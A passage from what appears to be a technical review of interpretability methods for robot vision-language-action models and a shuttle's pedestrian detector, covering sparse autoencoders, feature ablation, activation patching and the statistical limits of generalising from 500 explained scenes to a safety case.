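The closest reconstruction of the activations in the table left the robot unable to do anything. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a tiny error can select the wrong value, and these errors build up as the robot moves. π0.5 produces continuous movements and tolerates small errors. A close fit to the activations therefore doesn't prove that a reconstruction is faithful to the model, and researchers have to test the model's behaviour too.

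In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 autoencoders on five robot models and found a related failure. When they averaged the activations over the 50 tokens of a planned movement before rebuilding them, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the autoencoder reproduced over 95% of the variation. Averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and handling it. Buurmeijer and colleagues also average over tokens, but they add the same shift to every token, which preserves the differences between tokens.

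Removing a single feature tests whether the robot's performance depends on it. Jin and colleagues picked features whose activity changed at key moments, such as when the gripper closed. Removing one of these from OpenVLA lowered average success from 68.0% to 48.8%, while removing a random one made almost no difference. In the vision-language part of π0.5, no choice of feature lowered average success by more than 2.8 percentage points. In its action expert, most of the top-ranked features reduced success to nearly zero when removed. The drop was about as large on tasks other than the one used to select the feature, which suggests that these features support movement in general and so explain little about a particular decision.

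Grant and colleagues identified 79 concepts by finding features that were more active in tasks involving a given object, motion or place. Depending on the model, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, probably because several features represent the same concept. An engineer who removed one "pedestrian" feature from the shuttle's network and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the network did not use the concept.

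The names given to features are also uncertain. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual place vary together in the training data, so a feature can't separate them. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into a later run, a form of activation patching. When they did this on a real robot arm after moving the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. A feature labelled "bowl" might therefore represent the place where the bowl stood, and on a shuttle with one fixed route, a "crossing" feature might represent a certain part of the image.

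Jin and colleagues also state that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. When two features were amplified by half, the robot lifted a bowl 6 to 7 centimetres higher and still completed every trial. One of the two came from their random sample, so they had not selected it by its ranking.

### Which inputs each route covers

The table lists the kinds of input on which the studies discussed so far have shown each route.

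| Route | Images | Text | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up local scores | Object detectors | Robot models, as average effects of changed instructions | Detectors on road scans |
| Generating an input | Classifiers | – | Classifiers of single CAD objects |
| Concept vectors | Classifiers and object detectors | Robot models, together with images | – |
| Sparse autoencoders | Robot models, together with text | Robot models, together with images | – |

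XSPLAIN, which uses rotated channels, comes closest to filling the gap in concept-based explanations for point clouds, but the user has to recognise each concept from examples.

None of these studies traces a concept across image, text and point cloud in one network. "Crossing" would be a good concept to test in the shuttle, because the stripes are visible in the camera image, the paint reflects laser light more strongly than the road does, and the word appears in the instruction. An engineer could calculate three vectors in a layer after fusion, varying one input for each and keeping the other two fixed. If the vectors point in similar directions, she could subtract the image vector from the layer's activations and check whether the network also responds less to the laser points and the word. If they don't, a monitor built on the image vector could miss a crossing that appears only in the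 LiDAR data.

### From 500 scenes to the operational design domain

Suppose the developers have explained 500 detections of pedestrians and want to write in the safety case that the detector relies on upper bodies. Their reasoning might be:

1. Each local explanation correctly shows what the detector relied on in its scene.
2. The 500 scenes are representative of the operational design domain.
3. On average, the upper body has by far the highest score.
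4. What holds on average in a representative sample holds throughout the domain.
5. Therefore the detector relies on upper bodies throughout the domain.

The third premise is a calculation. The other three need evidence.

**Stable and correct local scores.** Averaging reduces random error. If each of 500 explanations had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the majority would still almost certainly be right. But errors with a common cause don't average out. For example, a method with a black baseline gives no credit to pure black pixels in any of the 500 scenes, so the average gives them none either, even if the model relies on them. The developers should therefore repeat the analysis with a second method or baseline, which will be more informative than adding another 500 scenes.

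**Representative sampling.** Researchers choose scenes partly by what their data contain. You and colleagues widened their range from 5–8 metres for cars to 0–20 metres for pedestrians because there were fewer of them. An average over detected pedestrians also leaves out everyone the detector missed. Even a large dataset can have the wrong mixture. In the data of Cao and colleagues, both detectors missed 31.2% of all objects, but a slow shuttle that only needs to detect objects within 30 metres would be somewhere between 5.2% and 19.7%. If the developers know how common each distance is on their route, they can weight the bands accordingly:

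$$\bar m = \sum_b p_b\, m_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of band $b$ on the route and $m_b$ its average in the sample. Weighting can't help with conditions that are missing from the sample altogether, such as snow.

**No rare exception.** The fourth premise is false as it stands. Suppose that in 1% of scenes the detector relies entirely on the stripes of the crossing. The stripes would receive about 1% of the average map, too little for anyone to notice. The developers could instead inspect all 500 maps individually. If they find no exception, they can say with 95% confidence that exceptions occur in fewer than about 0.6% of scenes like these. At 300 pedestrians a day, that rate would still allow almost two exceptions a day.

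Dividing the scenes into groups, as Cao and colleagues did by distance, makes exceptions easier to find but leaves fewer scenes in each group. With eight groups of about 62 scenes each, even if a group shows no exceptions, they could still occur in up to about 5% of scenes of that kind.

All testing generalises from samples, and 500 good explanations can reasonably support the conclusion that a detector usually relies on upper bodies. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how the detector handles a pedestrian whose upper body is behind a van, which a safety case has to address. The developers would do better to treat the general finding as a prediction and test it on a few hundred images of such pedestrians.
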